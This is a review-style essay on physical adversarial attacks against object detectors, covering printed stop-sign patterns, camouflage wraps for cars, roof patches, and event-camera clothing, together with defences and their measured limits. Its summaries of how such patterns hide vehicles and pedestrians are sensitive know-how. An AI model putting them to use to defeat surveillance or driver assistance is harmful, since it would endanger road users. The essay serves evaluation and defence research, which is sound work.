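Researchers have tested most physical attacks using parked cars, fixed signs or toys. These tests tend to overstate how much a pattern adds to a detector's errors, because the pattern has to work in fewer and easier views than it would on the road. But they can understate how often a detector will miss a moving object, and they can't reveal attacks that depend on movement. The argument over such tests began with stop signs in 2017.

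### The stop-sign dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that changes in distance and angle stop altered signs from fooling detectors. They used three standard methods to alter photographs of stop signs, designing each alteration for a single image. They then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign.

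| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at half a metre, but none worked at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues also drove a car towards larger prints fixed to a real stop sign. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but its results for altered and unaltered signs were otherwise similar. The researchers concluded that an altered sign would fool a car only within a narrow range of distances, and that a simple vote over recent frames would correct the error.

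The test from 1.5 metres was weak because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints, so the attacks had few detections to remove. Distance doesn't always weaken an attack, though. Lu and colleagues computed another set of prints against a sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns. The one-step version lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

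A bigger limitation was that none of these attacks was designed to work from other viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues addressed this with expectation over transformation. Besides their turtle, they printed a baseball that a classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints. The classifier gave another wrong label in 31 and the right one in 10.

Lu's group replied that fooling a classifier proves little about detectors. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they pointed out that Eykholt's group had resized every cropped sign to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector's box rarely fits the sign exactly, so the pattern also has to work off-centre. YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

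Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then designed an attack for this harder problem. They designed a poster to lower the highest "stop sign" score that YOLOv2 gave any box, under simulated changes in the sign's position, size and perspective. YOLOv2 missed the printed poster in 85.6% of frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. The same poster also worked against Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design it, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

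This showed that such patterns could exist but left open whether they were dangerous. The attacks worked from up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), and a car travelling at 35 miles per hour would have to start braking from much farther away. The sign also stayed still, and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles for future work.

### How much does the camera's path matter?

Designers of later attacks prepare them for many views but often test them from only a few. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that tests attacks along continuous camera paths. It offers ten objects, nine weather conditions, five camera paths, three detectors and four optimisation methods, for 5,400 combinations in total. The team sampled 100 of these and computed a new surface pattern for each. In 14 cases the detector couldn't find even the plain object, which left 86 to score. Of those,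 40 attacks succeeded, meaning that the detector's mAP for the object ended up below 0.5.

The table breaks this down by camera path. The paper gives percentages, and the counts are the only ones that fit them.

| Camera path | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Still, raised | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Still, in front | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| Tight orbit, about 5–10 m away | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Wide orbit, about 20–30 m away | 9 of 20 | 45% |
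| Flyover | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The team concludes that attacks succeed less often as the camera's path becomes more complex. The flyover result supports this, since distance, angle and framing all change during a flyover. The other results fit this conclusion less well. Attacks succeeded more often in tight orbits, which show the object from every side, than with a still camera in front of it. Overall, attacks succeeded in 14 of 26 cases (54%) with still cameras and 26 of 60 (43%) with moving ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

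The 78% for the raised camera is especially uncertain, because seven successes in nine cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. Each path had 20 cases in the original sample, so 11 of the 14 excluded cases came from this view. The detectors evidently had trouble detecting plain objects from this view, and objects they barely detect are easy to hide.

The type of object mattered more than the camera's path. Attacks succeeded on all 8 traffic lights and 8 of 10 buses, but on only 4 of 8 cars, 3 of 10 stop signs, 1 of 10 pedestrians and none of the 10 fire hydrants. In the team's statistical model, the object explained 22% of the fit, the camera path 10% and the choice of detector less than 1%. The team computed each pattern against the detector it was tested on, so the last figure doesn't show that a pattern works equally well on any detector.

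The object stayed in place in every case, so these results are about changes of viewpoint. They don't cover an object that blurs against a sharp background or changes shape as it moves.

### Older camouflage on new camera paths

Phute and colleagues also retested CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA on a simulated Audi. They compared these with plain paint, random noise and their own pattern, computed against DETR for a single view from a raised, stationary camera at noon in clear weather. The table gives DETR's mAP at clear noon, from 0 to 1, where lower values mean a more effective attack.

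| Surface | Still, raised | Still, in front | Flyover | Tight orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| The team's own pattern | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

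The team's own pattern shows most clearly how a stationary test can overstate the danger. It hid the car completely from the raised camera in all nine weather conditions but hardly worked in a wide orbit. RAUCA held up better but still left the car detectable much of the time.

In the flyover and the tight orbit, random noise lowered mAP at least as much as every other pattern except RAUCA. From the raised camera, it also brought mAP down to 0.10 or less at dusk, at night, in medium and heavy rain, and in heavy fog. Much of the published patterns' apparent success in bad conditions may therefore come from covering the car in a busy pattern, whether computed or random. CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA were also at a disadvantage because they had been computed against other detectors, so camera movement isn't the only reason they did badly.

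### A full-size car

Simulations leave out printing, real weather and the fitting of a flat film to a curved car. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a real Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with a pattern computed against YOLOv3. They parked it outdoors facing north, south, east and west, and photographed it from the ground at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up. They collected 394 images with and without the film. The table shows how the miss rate changed when the car was camouflaged.

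| Detector | Simulation | 1:24 scale model | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | not given | not given | 4.39% → 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% |
| SSD | not given | not given | 14.10% → 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | not given | not given | 13.60% → 10.40% |

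The increases in miss rate alone are hard to compare because the miss rates for the plain car differ so much. If each detector would have missed the camouflaged car wherever it missed the plain one, then in simulation the pattern hid the car in about 43% of the cases where YOLOv5 detected the plain car, but in only 14% with the real car. For RT-DETR, the figures are 58% and 2.5%.

Results on scale models, the usual substitute for real cars, were poor predictors of results on real ones. RT-DETR missed 63% of the camouflaged scale models but almost none of the full-size cars. YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged scale model less often than the plain one, although far more of the detector's bounding boxes were wrong.

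The pattern might have worked better on the car it was designed for. The team had computed it for a different car model, so they had to rescale parts of it to fit the Peugeot, blend the seams and enlarge the low-resolution design with software. Even plain cars were harder to detect in the simulation, where YOLOv5 missed 29% of them, compared with only 4% in the real photographs. The gap between simulation and reality therefore has several causes, and printing may not be the main one. In the earlier test of textures against video models, printed and digital versions worked almost equally well.

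The photographs of the plain car and the wrapped car were taken about a week apart, so the light and camera positions differed. After the wrapping, the miss rate fell by 1.4 percentage points for SSD and 3.2 points for Faster R-CNN. If differences between the two sessions caused these drops, they could also explain the 3.0-point increase in YOLO11's miss rate. YOLOv5's increase of 13.1 points is harder to explain this way.

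Di and colleagues took another 200 images between late afternoon and twilight, in which YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car 7.6% of the time. They suggest that dim light weakened the camouflage because the camera recorded less of the pattern's detail, but they give no evening results for the plain car. Faster R-CNN missed only 0.5% of the camouflaged cars in the evening, far fewer than the plain cars it missed by day, so the evening images were probably easier for other reasons too. In the ALLUDE simulation, however, dusk made even random noise work as camouflage.

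In 26 overhead drone images, detectors called the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. The team attributes this to the view, which shows the fully covered roof and hides the wheels. They report no overhead miss rates and no overhead images of the plain car. Liang's team had found that YOLOv3 often failed to recognise even a plain car from a steep angle, so the pattern may not be the only cause of these errors.

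### The same patch on parked and moving cars

Few studies have tested one pattern on the same object both still and moving. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did this with printed patches, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, fixed to car roofs and filmed from the tenth floor of a building. The table gives YOLOv3's average objectness score with the patch divided by its average score without it.

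| Car | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 |

Movement weakened the patch somewhat on the grey car. On the white car, the patch worked as well when the car was moving as when it was parked in the sun, but less well than when it was parked in the shade. If the plain grey car had a confidence score of 0.90, the patched one would average about 0.23 when parked and 0.31 when moving. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would miss the patched car in both cases, while one with a threshold of 0.25 would tend to miss it only when parked. This was a fairly easy test of movement, because a flat roof faces an overhead camera the whole time. The angle of a car door seen from the pavement changes much more as the car drives past.

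Du and colleagues also laid patterned strips on the ground around the cars. The strips lowered objectness more than the roof patch in digital tests (81% compared with 71%) but did worse outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran new digital tests, and the strips again lowered objectness more than the roof patch (86% compared with 73%). They used the 2021 results for the outdoor comparison and concluded that the best placement differs between digital and physical settings.

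That conclusion depends on the measure. In their own digital tests, the roof patch lowered mAP from 56.2% to 6.0% and the strips lowered it to 7.5%, so by mAP the roof patch was slightly better on screen too. A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP to 20.0%, so about 72% of the roof patch's effect required no optimisation.

### From single frames to commercial cars

Results on commercial cars have been mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. But when Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks on four car models, the overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attacks were not computed for.

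The published rates didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial model. The two successes came from the sticker attack by Eykholt's group, with a published rate of 18.9%, and the attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), with 46.1%.

Wang and colleagues also recalculated older results for cars that remember a sign once they have detected it. The apparent success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network. An average over frames or distances can therefore greatly overstate the danger to a complete system.

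### What stationary tests leave out

Stationary tests may understate the danger because they leave out motion and its effects. Fast objects blur, and moving wings and limbs change an object's shape. Attackers can also choose how to move, as when people confused a tracker just by walking. When a machine steers by its own camera, one error can lead to another, as in the umbrella attack on drones.

Some of these omitted factors work against the attacker. Walking made patterned clothes less effective, and blur can obscure small markings. The flapping-robot videos don't show whether movement helps or hinders the attack, because there was no motionless robot for comparison.

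Whether a stationary test overstates or understates the danger also depends on which danger it is meant to measure. Suppose a detector misses a plain object in 5% of frames when it is still and 40% when it moves fast, and misses a camouflaged object in 60% of frames when it is still and 70% when it moves fast. The camouflage adds 55 percentage points to the miss rate of the still object, but only 30 to that of the moving one. A stationary test would then overstate the effect of camouflage on a moving object by 25 points, which matters to someone deciding whether to defend against camouflage. But it would understate how often the detector misses the moving camouflaged object by 10 points, and someone deciding whether to rely on the detector needs that miss rate.

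A low average can also hide a reliable attack. The two attacks that worked on a commercial car did so every time, so an attacker who knew the car's model could have chosen one of them. A pattern that works from only one raised viewpoint may be enough against a surveillance camera fixed at that spot.

There is fairly good evidence that stationary tests overstate the danger of patterns on cars and road signs. There are too few controlled tests of fast objects, or of machines that steer by their own cameras, to say whether stationary tests overstate or understate the danger in those cases. The table compares the main types of test, assuming that researchers also test the plain object under the same conditions.

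| Type of test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a still object | Whether a real pattern causes errors at chosen distances, angles and light levels | Blur from movement, changes of shape, or how long a run of misses lasts |
| Moving camera, still object | Whether the effect survives changes of view, and at which distances the detector recovers | An object that blurs against a sharp background, moving parts, or movements chosen by the attacker |
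| Moving object | The combined effect of pattern, pose and blur, and how much movement contributes if there is also a still version | Whether a tracker, a memory or another sensor would correct the errors |
| Complete system | Whether a car or drone actually does the wrong thing, including when its errors change what its camera sees next | Which component failed, unless researchers can inspect it, or whether a different product would fail too |

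## Which defences work against camouflaged and moving objects?

Several defences protect a detector fairly well against a patch that covers a small part of an object. Most of them fail when the pattern covers the whole surface, and few researchers have tested them on moving objects. Retraining the detector has given the best results against both patches and full-surface patterns, but in a test with moving toy cars, one form of retraining made plain cars harder to detect. Systems that respond to movement or distance instead of appearance avoid some of these problems, although printed clothes have hidden people from a detector that uses an event camera.

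### Training on patched objects

A defender can paste patches onto the objects in the training images, so that the network learns to detect the objects despite the patches. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, did this for overhead views of cars. They used street footage and an attack from Du and colleagues, in which a printed patch is placed on the car's roof. They trained on only 780 images because a camera's owner rarely has more than a few hundred labelled images from the site.

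ARMOR trains YOLOv3 in three phases. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site. In the second, the software blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes a patch of random pixels onto the middle of each car. The network can no longer use the road as a clue, and it has to recognise cars with part of the roof covered. However, it also learns to report anything that isn't black, and it produces so many false boxes on normal images that average precision falls to 64%. The third phase mixes the original images with the blacked-out ones, which brings average precision back to 100%.

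When the attacker computed the patch with full knowledge of the defence, the mean confidence for cars was 0.62 with ARMOR and between 0.14 and 0.30 with the undefended detector, the fine-tuned one and several other defences. Most of the gain came from blacking out the backgrounds. Random patches alone raised the fine-tuned detector's mean confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the phase with blacked-out backgrounds raised it to 0.59.

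The comparison may overstate how well some of the other defences work, because the team attacked them with a patch computed for the fine-tuned detector rather than for the defence itself. The team also tried several variations on the attack against ARMOR. The strongest lowered its mean confidence to 0.48, compared with 0.62 in the original test and just below the common threshold of 0.50.

### ARMOR and moving cars

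The team used three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors to test motion blur safely. The table compares them with the full-size cars in the street. The printed patch was computed for the undefended detector.

| Cars | Patch | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size, street | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Full-size, street | Printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy, moving | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
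| Toy, moving | Printed | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The patch lowered the undefended detector's confidence in the moving toy cars from 0.92 to 0.11, despite the blur. With ARMOR, the patch made little difference, but confidence in the cars without a patch was only 0.65. The scores also varied widely, so ARMOR probably missed some of the unpatched cars at a threshold of 0.50.

Compared with fine-tuning, ARMOR scores 0.36 higher on a moving car with a patch and 0.30 lower on one without. If both kinds of car matter equally, ARMOR has the higher average only when more than 45% of moving cars carry patches, which is unlikely on any real road. If missing a patched car is ten times as bad as missing an unpatched one, the break-even share falls to about 8%. That trade-off might be acceptable for watching a gate for a hostile vehicle, but probably not for driver assistance, which has to detect every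 ordinary car.

Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies on features of the car itself, which blurring alters. The toys' unfamiliar look could be another cause, since the paper gives no results for the same toys standing still. Adding blurred cars to the training images might recover some of the loss, as it did in Sayed and Brostow's tests. The attacker in the blur test knew nothing about the defence, so a better-informed attacker might push the score below 0.59.

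### Training against whole outfits

ARMOR's training patches cover only the middle of a car. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted a detector that could also handle patterns covering a whole body. Their program places a square patch at random inside an object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and alters the half that most affect the network's error. It also changes every pixel in the image by at most 4 steps out of 255, in the direction that increases the error.

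The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision, in per cent, for detecting people under attacks computed with knowledge of each defence. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for whole outfits.

| Defence | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC (masks patches) | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi (masks patches) | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard (masks patches) | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
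| Training with faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training with patches alone left average precision below 2% against both outfits, so the faint changes to the whole image were essential. The protection also depended on the detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer detector, average precision against AdvTexture was only 16.8%.

The outfits in these tests were computer renderings. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough, because attacks usually get weaker when printed. Printing may weaken the pattern, but movement can also weaken the defended detector, as it may have done with ARMOR. They also ran their detector on four real videos of people wearing such clothes and report, without giving figures, that it found the wearers in most frames.

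### Finding and masking the patch

A defender can avoid retraining the detector by searching each image for a patch and covering it before running the detector. LGS smooths areas with unusually abrupt changes between pixels. NAPGuard uses a second network trained to recognise patches, and NutNet looks for areas that differ statistically from ordinary images.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine patch defences with 11 detectors. Patches lowered average precision for detecting people to 30.7%, and the best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5%. PAD did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image. Even the fastest defence, SAC, took 44 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for video at 30 frames per second, where a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds.

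Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) présent the Themis defence in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. To find an adversarial patch, Themis looks for a small area that produces the strongest responses in the network's first layer, covers it and checks whether the detections change. To save time, it does this search only in occasional key frames and uses optical flow to estimate where the patch has moved in the frames between. Themis raised mAP under attack from 0.03 to 0.66.

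These methods rely on the pattern standing out from its surroundings and on enough of the object remaining after masking. Perfectly masking a patch that covers 10% of a person leaves plenty for the detector, but if an outfit covers 90%, little more than the head, hands and shoes remains. That helps explain why the masking defences in the table performed so badly against whole outfits. The software may also miss the pattern entirely. Huang and colleagues found that NAPGuard flagged only one of 525 images of their AdvSerial clothes. Zheng and colleagues leave tests on printed clothes and cars to future work.

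### Guarantees against a single patch

An attacker who knows how a masking method works can often design a patch to evade it. Certified defences instead come with a proof that no patch of a given kind can hide a particular object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. It combines the boxes from these runs with those from the full image.

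Suppose a car extends from 40% to 60% of the way across the frame, and a patch on it runs from 42% to 48%. Splitting the frame at 50% lets the software remove the whole patch and keep half the car. If the detector can still find the car from that half, the patch can't hide it, whatever its pattern. But if camouflage covers the whole car, any mask that removes the paint also removes all or nearly all of the car.

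The guarantee is limited even for small patches. On one standard set of photographs, with a patch covering 1% of the image, it held for 68.0% of objects when the patch was far from the object, but for only 22.5% when the patch was on it. In these results, any box that overlapped the object at all counted as a detection. In a 1920 by 1080 frame, a square patch covering 1% of the image is 144 pixels wide and would cover most of the pedestrian in the earlier example, who was about 170 pixels tall.

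In *Adversarial Background*, a conference poster, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues report an attack that puts a pattern over the whole scene. In simulation, it lowered the share of people detected by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only one patch of limited size, so this result doesn't disprove it. In a physical test on a 70-inch monitor, the attack prevented detection in 70% of video frames. An attacker outdoors would have to cover much of the background, and a moving person would soon leave the covered area.

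### Does the object move like its label?

A patch can make a network label a person "car", but it doesn't change how the person moves. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) describe in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks whether the path and shape of an object's bounding box fit its label. In real-world tests with patches shown on screens or projected, it detected 96% of attacks on average. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) applies the same idea to uncrewed boats, as its full title indicates, by checking whether disguised vessels move like the class they resemble.

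PercepGuard needs a label and a path, so it can't check an object that the detector never finds. Xie and colleagues accordingly list it as a defence against mislabelling but not hiding. It would also be less effective if the disguised object moved like the thing it was mistaken for. For example, a flapping robot would be harder to catch if it were labelled as a bird than as an umbrella.

*VOGUES* describes a related system that checks whether an object's parts behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks and raised false alarms in 3.29% of harmless cases. Attacks are rare, and if only one object in 1,000 carried one, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

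An attacker can also try to make the outputs of different models agree. Xie and colleagues designed a version of their umbrella that misleads a tracker, a detector and a pose estimator into giving matching results.

### Do two networks agree?

Instead of comparing frames, a defender can compare two networks on the same frame. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, pair an object detector with a segmentation network, which outlines each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The consistency score is equivalent to:

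score = 2 × matching pairs ÷ (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation network)

A low score triggers an alarm. With digital noise over the whole image, the best pairs of networks gave a clean image a higher score than an attacked one 99.9% of the time. This fell to 95% when the attacker tried to mislead both networks in the same way.

The team then drove a car with a camera towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network found it, and the system recorded an alert. The alert did not affect the driving, and the paper gives no detection rate for this test.

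The formula suggests that one hidden object could easily go unnoticed in a busy street. If the segmentation network finds a sign and one car, and the detector finds only the car, the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If there are nine cars and the detector misses only the sign, the score is 18 ÷ 19, or 0.95. Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.91 for clean images with one pair of networks, so 0.95 would look normal. Checking each object separately would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help if a pattern hid the object from both networks. The gradient-calibration camouflage weakened both YOLOv3 and a segmentation network, Mask R-CNN.

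### Detecting the movement itself

With a fixed camera, a motion detector can use background subtraction, which compares each frame with a stored picture of the background instead of with the previous frame. Bright camouflage should make an object easier to find this way. Paint that matches the background might defeat this method, but a moving object passes in front of many backgrounds and can't match them all.

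The stored picture has to adapt to changes in light, for example by mixing in 1% of each new frame. If a car stops, the stored picture at that spot is 63% car after 100 frames, or about three seconds, and the car gradually disappears from the output. Rain and shadows can also cause false alarms.

Optical flow is more useful when the camera moves, because software can look for areas that move differently from the rest of the scene. *Implicit Motion Handling for Video Camouflaged Object Detection* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used movement to find camouflaged objects. Letting the network learn the movement itself worked better than precomputing optical flow, because errors in the flow built up and lowered accuracy by 10.79%.

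Patches can mislead flow networks too. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that one such attack worked well on networks that compress the image and then expand it, but poorly on those that estimate movement at several scales. Masking the patch may not help, since Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) found in *Detection Defenses* that two masking methods made flow estimates worse on clean scenes and made all but one of the networks they tested more vulnerable to patches. Nobody seems to have published a test of flow-based detection on a moving object with adversarial camouflage.

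### Clothes that hide people from event cameras

Event cameras avoid most motion blur, but in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed black-and-white clothes that hide a moving person from a detector that uses an event camera. In their simulation, a pixel records an event whenever its brightness changes by about 22%. If white cloth is ten times as bright as black cloth, an edge between them produces about 11 events as it crosses a pixel. A still pattern in steady light produces none, so with a fixed camera the attack depends on the wearer's movement.

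Researchers made the adversarial clothes from printed paper and filmed people with a fixed event camera. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector missed the wearer in 74.3% of short indoor sequences, compared with 4.3% and 0% for two sets of ordinary clothes. Outdoors, it missed the wearer in 46.0% of sequences, with no ordinary clothes for comparison. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced the miss rates for the adversarial clothes to 37.9% indoors and 21.6% outdoors. In simulation, a pattern on the legs worked much better than one on the upper body, perhaps because legs move more and produce more events.

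The camera also recorded ordinary grey images, and the team used YOLOv7 to mark the people in them. The clothes evidently didn't hide the wearers from YOLOv7 in those images, so a system that combined the two detectors could have found them.

### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar measures distance with radio waves and can also measure how fast an object is approaching. Paint doesn't change an object's shape or speed, so a pattern designed to fool a camera-based detector should have little effect on either sensor, although it may change how strongly the surface reflects the laser.

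Attackers can also fool lidar by sending false laser pulses that create objects that aren't there. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a defence that compares each object's position with the one predicted from its earlier movement. *ADoPT* (2023), which checks the measured points from frame to frame, reports finding fake cars in 97.2% of cases. Neither method looks for hidden objects. The 2021 paper also cites an attack meant to hide objects from cameras and lidar at once, so a second sensor makes hiding harder but not impossible.

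Fast movement also makes it harder to combine sensors, because their measurements have to refer to the same moment. If the lidar data are a thirtieth of a second late, the flying robot in the earlier example has moved 17 centimetres, more than half its width, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second has moved one metre. The software may then treat the two measurements as separate objects or discard one as an error.
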